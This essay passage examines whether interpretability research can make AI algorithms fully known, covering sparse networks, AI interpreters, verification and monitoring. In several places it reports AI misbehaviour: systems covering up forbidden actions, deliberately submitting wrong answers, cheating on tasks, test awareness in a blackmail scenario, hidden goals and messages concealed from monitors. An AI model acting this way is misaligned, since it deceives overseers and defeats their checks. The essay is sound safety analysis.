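Engineers have a similar problem with ordinary software, because distant parts of a program can affect the part they are reading. Programming languages help by restricting which parts can affect each other, but in a transformer every layer can use the output of earlier layers. The objection is strongest against guarantees and against the known-algorithm condition, which tolerates fewer mistakes than ordinary engineering does.

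A mathematician in the same discussion raised the related possibility that researchers might explain a model separately on many small sets of inputs without ever finding one explanation that holds for all of them. Attribution graphs are already somewhat like this, since each describes a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to combine them by studying the connections between features across all prompts. They succeeded with two-digit addition but found most other connections hard to understand, partly because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them.

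### Anthropic's change of course

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced a change similar to Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly worked on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully. Over the past year, it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text were making better progress.

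Lindsey's other reasons are about urgency. Developers can partly monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and they need an answer before there is a complete theory of neural networks.

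These are good reasons to change priorities even if full reverse engineering is possible, so Anthropic's decision is only partial evidence against the ambitious goal. The decision also fits Amodei's 2027 target fairly well, since detecting most problems never required a complete account. The team already bases some of its working monitors on the newer methods, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Goodfire, where Cammarata did his audit of neurons, remains publicly committed to the ambitious goal. Its *on optimism for interpretability* argues that engineers can make the most advanced AI systems understandable, and that the question is whether they can do it before companies widely deploy superintelligent ones.

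The Jacobian lens, one of Anthropic's recent tools, is an example of this change. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input rose slightly. The lens averages these tables over many pieces of text to produce a fixed rule for translating a layer's activations into the concepts they represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters and discards those that give poor readings. It is better at revealing the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. On a question like the one about Dallas, a researcher using the lens might see "Texas" appear partway through the network, but would need a different method to find out how the model arrived at it.

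## Could readable designs or AI researchers close the gap?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their approach after years of trying to explain networks that were not designed to be explainable. Developers could instead train networks that are easier to read. They could also use AI systems to do the reading, since these work faster than people and in greater numbers.

### Designing for transparency

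MIRI tried to make AI readable by replacing gradient descent. In November 2018, Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that its researchers were looking for new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". The replacement had to be as widely applicable as gradient descent but not as efficient, and Soares wrote that it would not be classifying images any time soon. MIRI wanted to start again because it thought a very powerful AI built on the principles of current systems would be too opaque to align.

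Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky did not have enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because progress was slow compared with how soon they thought AGI might arrive. He did not know whether the fault lay in the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the problem. MIRI had kept the technical details private, so outsiders can't tell either. A small group's failure to find a transparent alternative in about three years is only weak evidence that none exists.

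### Networks with most of their weights at zero

Later projects have kept gradient descent but restricted the networks it can produce. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, their program kept the largest weights in each grid and set the others to zero. The share it kept fell during training from 100% to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection, so each neuron has few inputs and outputs, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

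To measure how readable the networks were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed level, then counted the connections in the circuit that remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

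The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit helps the model choose between one closing bracket and two at the end of a Python list, where a nested list needs two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Longer text dilutes this average. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens would exceed it with an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens would average only 0.05. The researchers therefore expected the model to leave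 out the second bracket when the list was long, and it did. The same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability. This is a small but clear case of one of Soares's signs of deep understanding, that people can name ways to exploit a model before anyone finds them by trial.

The researchers chose the circuits they studied closely because they looked simple, and each took one person about a day of work. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked about larger circuits in a comment on leogao's announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), noting that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers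 accept in the paper that complex behaviour would produce extremely large circuits, and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, so a model that normally takes a day to train would take between three months and almost three years on the same hardware. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, a larger network is more capable and easier to read, so some improvement is possible. But Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the networks readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

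Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the most capable ordinary ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train new models is a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team would also like to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model to match an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with the colons that end some lines of Python had a weaker effect. The team suggests that developers could train a bridged sparse model only on an important kind of behaviour,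 such as deception.

A small circuit can also give a wrong description of the network it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with English sentences and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then invented a senseless task in which the correct next word was "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same words with a boy's name. There was no reason for the network to have learned this rule, but the pruning method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy.

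In another test, the full network mostly predicted "him" or "her" to match the gender of the first name in a sentence. Many of the circuits instead predicted the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. Both rules give the right answer when the two names differ in gender, as they did in every sentence Drori used for pruning, but they disagree when the genders match. Drori attributes the mismatch to the pruning method, not to sparse training. Gao and colleagues had written that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

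Limiting the number of active neurons seems to sacrifice less efficiency than limiting the number of connections between them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute at each token. Given a description of one of these neurons, a language model could tell with 87% accuracy whether it would be active in a passage. Accuracy was 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers estimate that a model with 8 active neurons per layer needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total as one with 64 to predict text equally well.

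They also found small circuits, but they did so by removing everything else, and that kind of test gave misleading results in Drori's experiments. One circuit of 11 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's prediction of "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". But when the researchers removed those 11 neurons, "eat" kept about a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons must contribute too.

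### Networks that convert into programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that convert exactly into Python programs. Each part of the network reads a fixed set of named variables and writes its result to a new one, instead of adding it to a shared running total. An attention head follows a rule for which value to look for, and blocks of neurons act as lookup tables. Gradient descent can't adjust all-or-nothing choices, so training starts with a mixture of the options for each choice and gradually narrows it to one. The programs performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks such as sorting lists and finding names in text, and a programmer can step through them with an ordinary debugger.

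The Python code covers the whole network and is perfectly faithful to it, but that does not guarantee that the code is understandable or correct. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studied such programs on nine tasks. One program, which reports how often each number occurs in a list, answered every test question correctly. But when given seven 4s, it counted seven and answered six. No training example had required the answer "seven", so seven was not among its possible answers. The researchers added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, which were right on all 335,922 possible lists of one to seven items drawn from six symbols.

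Another program ranks the numbers in a list by frequency. The researchers could trace individual mistakes. In one, the program counted the 4s correctly, but the weight on that count lowered the right answer's score more than a wrong answer's. They did not recover the full ranking method. Each answer depends on a sum of many such contributions, and writing the sum in Python does not make it easier to follow.

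The final sharpening can also greatly reduce accuracy. Partway through training, one network added numbers with 90.5% accuracy, but the program researchers extracted from it at that point was right only 14.2% of the time. The network in *Weights to Code* produces algebraic formulas, which are less restrictive than lookup tables over a fixed set of values. These methods have so far produced programs for small, separate tasks, not for a general language model.

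Ordinary training sometimes produces program-like networks without any of these restrictions. Huang and colleagues found that the architecture, the random starting weights and the moment training stops all affect whether a small transformer works on longer inputs, and therefore whether they can decompile it. A developer could train several networks and keep the readable ones, although this would be very expensive for a large model.

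### AI systems as interpreters

Even a small sparse network can have tens of thousands of nonzero weights, too many for people to examine one at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a language model to examine them instead. Their program removes a single weight, records where the network's predictions change most, and prompts the language model for a short rule that picks out those places. The program then restores the weight only where the rule applies and measures how much of the lost performance returns on new text. One weight, for example, mattered only at the words "import" and "from".

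The program found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% of those in two ordinary models. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They mostly refer to a few neighbouring words, so weights with more complicated roles count as failures. Stronger language models found rules for more of the weights, which suggests that the figures will rise as these models improve.

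AI agents can also plan and run experiments. Goodfire, whose researchers used agents to describe the neurons of a much larger model, sells an interpretability agent called Silico for $1,000 a month. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that this pays for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, which a person supervises much as a professor supervises students. In a one-day contest at the company, staff built classifiers for biological risks and removed half the parameters from some models without hurting their performance. These are a vendor's claims, and although the resulting tools are useful, they don't explain how a whole model works. Balsam compares a network to an old codebase that researchers have become good at reading but still can't rewrite.

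### What a theorem has and an explanation lacks

In mathematics, AI agents have already completed a project too large for any one person. Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of agents had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents, directed by Axiom's staff, finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

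They could work so quickly because a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, accepts or rejects every step. Agents can divide the main statement, which is written in a formal language, into smaller statements and prove these separately. Nobody has to trust the agents, because a wrong proof will not pass. People only need to check that the main statement and its definitions mean what they should and that the proof assistant works.

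Nobody has written a corresponding statement for an explanation of a language model. One candidate is that a certain program gives the same outputs as the network. This is formal enough, but the network's own weights satisfy it, as does an exact translation with millions of lines. A short program will usually make some mistakes, so the statement would have to specify how many to allow, on which inputs, and whether rare but dangerous ones count for more. A proof that a model is honest would be more useful, but nobody knows how to define honesty in terms of weights and activations.

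Even the field's basic concepts lack agreed definitions. Winer admits that the Alignment Research Center has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the estimates it wants. Gao and colleagues list defining faithfulness and interpretability among their unsolved problems.

Without a formal statement, agents have to work towards a substitute score. Drori's senseless task shows that a search for small circuits with a low loss will find some whether or not the network uses them, and agents could produce these misleading circuits much faster than people. Agents do better when the question is formal. For instance, an internal OpenAI model found and proved the counterexample to one of the Alignment Research Center's conjectures.

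Experiments provide a weaker check. People could ask an agent to predict how a model will behave in situations the agent has not seen, as the researchers did with long lists and the bracket circuit. Passing many such tests would justify some confidence in the agent, but the tests would cover only the situations somebody thought to try.

### Verified code in place of the network

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a way around this problem in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Developers would train a network to do a task. AI systems would then extract what it had learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a formal specification. If developers then ran the code in place of the network, the code would not have to be a faithful explanation of how the network works, because the proof would be about the code.

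Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark, did this on a small scale when they extracted a program for binary addition and proved it correct. Lee and colleagues checked their counting program in a similar way, using an automatic logic solver to compare it with a formal description of the task. The solver found a list that the program got wrong.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents the first automatic method for verifying programs in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. No method can verify every transformer, because the general problem is undecidable. The paper therefore proposes verifying a readable program that stands in for the network.

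To produce a general AI, the extraction would have to preserve the abilities that made the network worth training, and the losses that Lee and colleagues measured suggest this will be difficult. The AI would also need a specification to be proved against. Suppose the specification were that the system never helps anyone build a weapon. Somebody would have to define "help" and "weapon" formally, model the parts of the world that the system can affect, and connect the definitions and the model to the representations in the extracted code. This resembles Arbital's problem of defining diamonds for an AI whose model of the world may change. The proof would be only as good as the match between the formal description and the world. A narrower specification, such as that a program never unlocks a door without the right key, is more realistic.

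### Known to whom?

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, people would have to understand the specification and trust the proof checker, but they would not have to understand the code. Whether such a system would meet the known-algorithm condition depends on who has to know the algorithm.

The definition on Arbital requires "human-understood algorithms", and in the discussion below it Yudkowsky pictured builders who could monitor an AI's thoughts without "getting the AI to help us out". He was describing a situation in which transparency was easy to achieve, so his remark doesn't rule out using AI tools. But he also thought it "extremely probable" that AI systems able to design other AI algorithms would be no help with alignment or control. One of his examples was Eurisko, a program that improved itself to some extent but left its creator, Douglas Lenat, to solve all the problems of control.

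Christiano replied that he was not convinced. He thought the most likely obstacle was that researchers can test AI improvements by experiment, but may be able to check alignment work only by asking a person. He thought this might make AI systems less useful for alignment, but did not imply that they would be no help. The results so far fit his position better, since AI systems already describe large numbers of neurons and weights, and do their most reliable work where a formal check exists. However, describing a neuron is much easier than controlling a powerful AI.

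People arguably know an algorithm if AI systems understand it and people can consult those systems. Engineers already rely on software to search and analyse programs too large for any one person to know in full. Mathematicians treat the classification of finite simple groups as known, although very few of them can follow the whole proof. If an AI could answer any question about a network in terms people understood, with evidence they could check, people would have about as much access to the network's algorithm as engineers have to a large company's code.

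One objection to this is that the condition was meant to let people follow an AI's reasoning for themselves. If only a second AI can follow that reasoning, people have to trust the second AI, whose own algorithm may be just as obscure. A third AI that explained the second would raise the same problem. People could ask several models to check each other's reports, but models with similar training might make the same mistakes. Formal proofs remove the need for trust, but only for the properties that somebody has managed to state.

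An explanation found by an AI agent would count towards the condition if people could use it. If an agent had discovered the bracket circuit, for example, people could still have learned how it works and predicted its failure on long lists. An explanation as large as the network would not count, however accurate it was, because only a machine could use it. More agents would help people find a short explanation of a network that has one, but they could not reduce a model's arithmetic to a few rules if it really consists of thousands of separate ones.

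## Would a known algorithm make the system safe?

Suppose people and their AI agents found a short, accurate explanation of everything a powerful model does. Yudkowsky wanted known algorithms because they would let builders monitor an AI's thoughts, limit its capabilities and avoid some problems with how it represents the world and itself. Researchers who study a finished network would gain this knowledge only after training, rather than from the start as he intended, and the delay matters more for some of these benefits than for others.

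### Knowledge by design and knowledge after training

Monitoring suffers least when a researcher works out what a network's variables stand for after training, instead of a programmer naming them in advance, because anyone who knows what they stand for can follow them as the network runs. But the researcher has to accept whatever representations training produced, and these may be harder to read than ones a designer could have chosen. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, Yudkowsky predicts that an AI's concepts will be too alien to translate well into human ones, even if people can see them. The readable neurons that Cammarata and others found are evidence against this, at least for models that learned from human writing.

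Other items on Yudkowsky's list apply to any very capable AI, however people came to know its algorithm. Such an AI would consider options that people would never think of, and the effects of its actions would depend on a world that nobody fully understands. Programmers can trace where a chess program's strange move leads because the rules of chess determine what can follow. But overseers who read every step of an AI's plan to release a new enzyme might still not know what the enzyme would do. Transparency could therefore let overseers see that an AI meant harm, but they would not always be able to tell that a well-meant plan was harmful.

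A monitor can also detect only the thoughts that an AI actually has. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, quotes a warning about this from Evan Hubinger, who led the paper on learned optimisation. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might still take the chance when it came. A monitor would find nothing until then, whereas people who knew the whole algorithm could work out beforehand what the model would do.

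Capability limits are harder to add after training. Researchers can learn from a finished network which capabilities will separate cleanly, but they may find that two capabilities a designer could have kept apart share most of their parts. Segerie's example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. This knowledge probably includes ordinary facts such as the date, the location and what the user needs, and a model without those facts would be less useful. Studying a trained network is more helpful for checking whether a limit works than for adding one. Shone and Dunlap used it to check models trained to forget hazardous knowledge.

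In the known-algorithm, non-self-improving design, fully knowing the algorithm could make self-improvement harder to prevent. Segerie argues that if somebody could rewrite GPT-4 as modular, annotated code, people or programs could improve that code in many ways, and recursive self-improvement would probably become possible. A system written in readable code from the beginning would have the same problem.

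The remaining benefit concerns how a system views its own thinking. Arbital warns that an AI may think in one way and prefer to think in another. If the gap is large, the AI may build tools outside itself to close it, and even constant supervision might miss some cases. Researchers who understood a trained network could perhaps measure the gap and watch for such tools. A designer could try to keep the gap small from the start, but researchers who found a large gap in a finished network would have to repair it.

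### From diagnosis to repair

Yudkowsky doubts that finding a problem leads to fixing it. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines that DeepMind discovers its AI is planning to kill everyone and refuses to run it. In this scenario, Facebook's researchers destroy the world two years later. He writes that knowing a moderately powerful system has such a plan does not enable anyone to build a more powerful system without one.

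Segerie quotes two related objections. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that if an audit finds that a model is fine, the model would have been fine without the audit, and that if the audit finds it is deadly, its developer will hold it back and somebody else will deploy a similar one. Charlie Steiner added that developers who try again without understanding what went wrong will probably get the same result.

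Steiner's objection is also a good argument for knowing the algorithm, since an explanation, unlike an alarm, can show what went wrong. Lee and colleagues used such an explanation on a small scale when they traced their counting program's mistake to a gap in its training examples and filled the gap. Nobody has done anything comparable for a dangerous goal in a large model.

Finding the cause of a model's behaviour can also prevent an unnecessary fix. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast about AI risk and other global problems, about a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. His team found that the model was just very confused. Developers who had only seen the behaviour might have tried to remove a motive that the model didn't have.

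Understanding a system may still not be enough to design a better one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, told Segerie that safety by design comes from understanding what happens inside neural networks. Another commenter compared this with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. A physicist could understand how one works and still spend decades failing to design a version that factories can make cheaply. The comparison is fair for a completely new design, but Lee and colleagues didn't need one because they could correct the old training data.

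Retraining a model until a detector stops finding anything wrong is the riskiest kind of repair. Yudkowsky argues that this favours both aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Suppose that each round of retraining has a 10% chance of removing a dangerous tendency, a 10% chance of hiding it from the detector and an 80% chance of changing nothing. Developers who continue until the detector finds nothing will be left with a hidden danger half the time, even though the detector worked when they started. If they know what causes the tendency, they can change that and keep the detector out of training, so that it remains a fair check.

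Developers who can't repair a model can still decide not to use it, but this may not gain much time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading US companies are often a few months apart and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. If one company found a dangerous tendency and stopped, others could reach the same point within months.

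Shah's argument leaves out the possibility that the evidence would persuade the others to stop too. But a technical account of a model's activations may persuade fewer people than watching the model misbehave would. One commenter on Nanda's later essay about deception doubted that anyone could convince others with non-behavioural evidence.

Segerie also argues that complete understanding would still leave people in danger. People know how atomic bombs work, and there have still been several close calls. The known-algorithm condition was never meant to deal with dangers like this, where a machine does what it was built to do. Segerie's other comparison, to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, is closer to Yudkowsky's concern. Reading Voldemort's mind would not make anyone safe around him. It would help guards detect his escape plans, but only if he were already locked up.

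### Christiano's doubts about self-modification

Paul Christiano questioned whether the non-self-improving half of the design addressed a separate problem. He wrote in the Arbital discussion that he saw no meaningful difference between an AI modifying itself and AI systems designing AI. Researchers already used powerful software to build AI, and he expected that software to take over more of the work until people no longer contributed.

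Christiano argued that if people know how to align one year's AI systems, using those systems to help design the next year's would not make the new ones significantly harder to align. If an AI built an uncontrolled successor against its developers' wishes, they would have lost control of that AI before it started building. He thought self-modification would be a distinct danger only if AI could advance so abruptly that a small failure inside one project grew into a catastrophe.

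He did accept that keeping the same design for longer could make control easier, especially if the control methods depend on the details of that design. This exception matters for interpretability because an explanation of a network depends on its exact weights. A general alignment method might carry over to the next generation, but researchers would have to redo much of the explanation.

Yudkowsky replied that aligning an AI is generally harder than making it capable. He saw human evolution the same way, since natural selection produced intelligence without solving any problem of control. He thought his design would matter only if a large, well-funded organisation could stay ahead of smaller rivals without the kinds of AI assistance that make a system hard to understand. Christiano thought holding back in this way would require the world to coordinate, and that it was "clearly doomed" unless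 people became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily dire.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their models have contributed to their own development and will continue to do so. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, which includes the claim that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

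The companies' models and staff together form a process that improves itself, and Christiano saw no important difference between such a process and a network that rewrites itself. This weakens the argument that a network with fixed weights satisfies the condition because it doesn't rewrite itself while it runs. Mathur reports that Amodei has called for legislation to limit recursive self-improvement. Such a law would be a step towards the coordination that Christiano thought the plan needed.

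### How an explanation goes out of date

Retraining can make an explanation obsolete by changing the weights it describes. A commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) worried that deployed agents would keep learning from unfamiliar situations. Someone, apparently Nanda, replied that interpretability tools would probably break only if the extra training used a sizeable fraction of the original computing power, and that developers would do this rarely enough to build new tools each time, such as a new sparse autoencoder. The commenter then suggested that future models might learn all the time, as people do. The answer was that this much training would be so expensive that developers could also afford to update their tools regularly.

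This is a good answer about the work of rebuilding tools, which computers can do automatically. It is less reassuring about a complete explanation, because people would have to check which parts were still true. A little training can also add a narrow behaviour, such as a response to a secret phrase, while leaving most features as they were. The old tools would then seem to work as well as before but could miss this important change.

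Models also learn without any change to their weights. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, a language model can apply them for the rest of the conversation. Someone who knew the learned algorithm would know how the model learns rules from text, but not which rules it will have learned by the end of a long task. Similarly, a programmer who understands every line of a spreadsheet program doesn't know what a company's spreadsheets calculate. Agents can also save notes for later sessions. Another commenter on Nanda's essay pointed out that many agents write these notes in English, so people can read them, though readers might not know how the agent will use them.

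Other parts of a procedure may lie outside the network. Segerie gives the example of a system that follows recipes from a book, so that even a perfect explanation of the system would leave out the recipes. If an agent writes a program and runs it, people can read the program. But if the agent gives part of the job to another trained network, people also need an explanation of that network and of how the two influence each other. Segerie suggests building AI from smaller models that exchange messages in plain English, which people could check, though he accepts that the models might hide information in innocent-looking text.

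A system designed to be understood would have an advantage only when it was retrained. Its builders could try to keep each update small enough to read, as Arbital proposed. If the system learned from its surroundings or worked with other agents, its builders would also have to keep track of those surroundings or agents.

### Would partial knowledge be enough?

Developers already rely on partial knowledge. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the tools that Anthropic uses to translate activations into text. The tool has two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both modules when the rebuilt activation matches the original,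 so the description has to contain as much of the relevant information as possible.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the two copies could in principle come to use a phrase in a sense no human reader would guess. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main examples with independent methods.

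They applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, Claude learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026), the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time, but in most of those evaluations Claude's written reasoning hardly mentioned it. A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model believes it is being tested.

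Lindsey describes monitors that Anthropic runs in production but does not yet trust as a primary line of defence. They give people some of the access to an AI's thoughts that Yudkowsky wanted, but a description of a thought can leave things out, and it does not explain how the model arrived at that thought.

Simpler tools can be useful too. Nanda's team compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders on tests that included jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The models often complied, but their activations still represented the request as harmful, and a probe could detect this about 99.9% of the time using little compute. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people would probably be too impressed by this, because attackers had not yet had much chance to try to fool the probes.

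In his 2025 essay, Nanda is much less optimistic about finding deception reliably. He used to accept the argument that a deceptive AI could easily fake its words but not its thoughts, so only interpretability could expose it. He now thinks he was holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. He suggests, as a rough definition, that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he expects neither approach to reach this for superintelligence without major breakthroughs. He is not very confident, partly because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers would discover.

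Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those actions will get past both. If they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. Interpretability is valuable here because it probably makes different mistakes from behavioural tests. The behavioural tests Nanda suggests include setting traps for a model, asking many copies of it the same question when they can't coordinate, and editing its written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested.

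Segerie went further in 2023 and argued that for almost any purpose, some other method would probably work better than interpretability. He expected that the first AI systems able to plan a catastrophe would need to write out their reasoning, which people could monitor more easily than activations. He also thought that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a model, the company would probably have found it by ordinary prompting.

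Written reasoning now looks less dependable than it did then. The Decoder describes a model that listed ten correct answers in its reasoning but submitted only five, and deliberately changed two to wrong ones. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI has changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before producing each token of written reasoning. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less written reasoning for people to read.

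Researchers have used interpretability to find things that ordinary tests missed. A later commenter on Segerie's post cited an OpenAI experiment with two versions of GPT-4o, one of which had learned to cheat on tasks. Both scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but a feature associated with a toxic persona was more active in the version that cheated. In another experiment, which Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and had several teams compete to find it. Most of them succeeded, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. These results weaken Segerie's claim that other methods are nearly always better, though they don't show that interpretability tools would find every hidden goal.

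One commenter on Nanda's essay proposed a way to get a guarantee from partial knowledge. If people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, which might contain a deceptive mechanism. Another commenter answered that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. A third objected that the exact values of activations might carry more information than their labels describe, and that many rules that make sense separately could have unexpected effects when combined.

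A commenter on Segerie's post estimated that, for a model with a trillion weights, even an explanation capturing only about 90% of what training had put into each part would run to at least 200,000 pages. Someone who read 300 pages a day would need almost two years to finish it.
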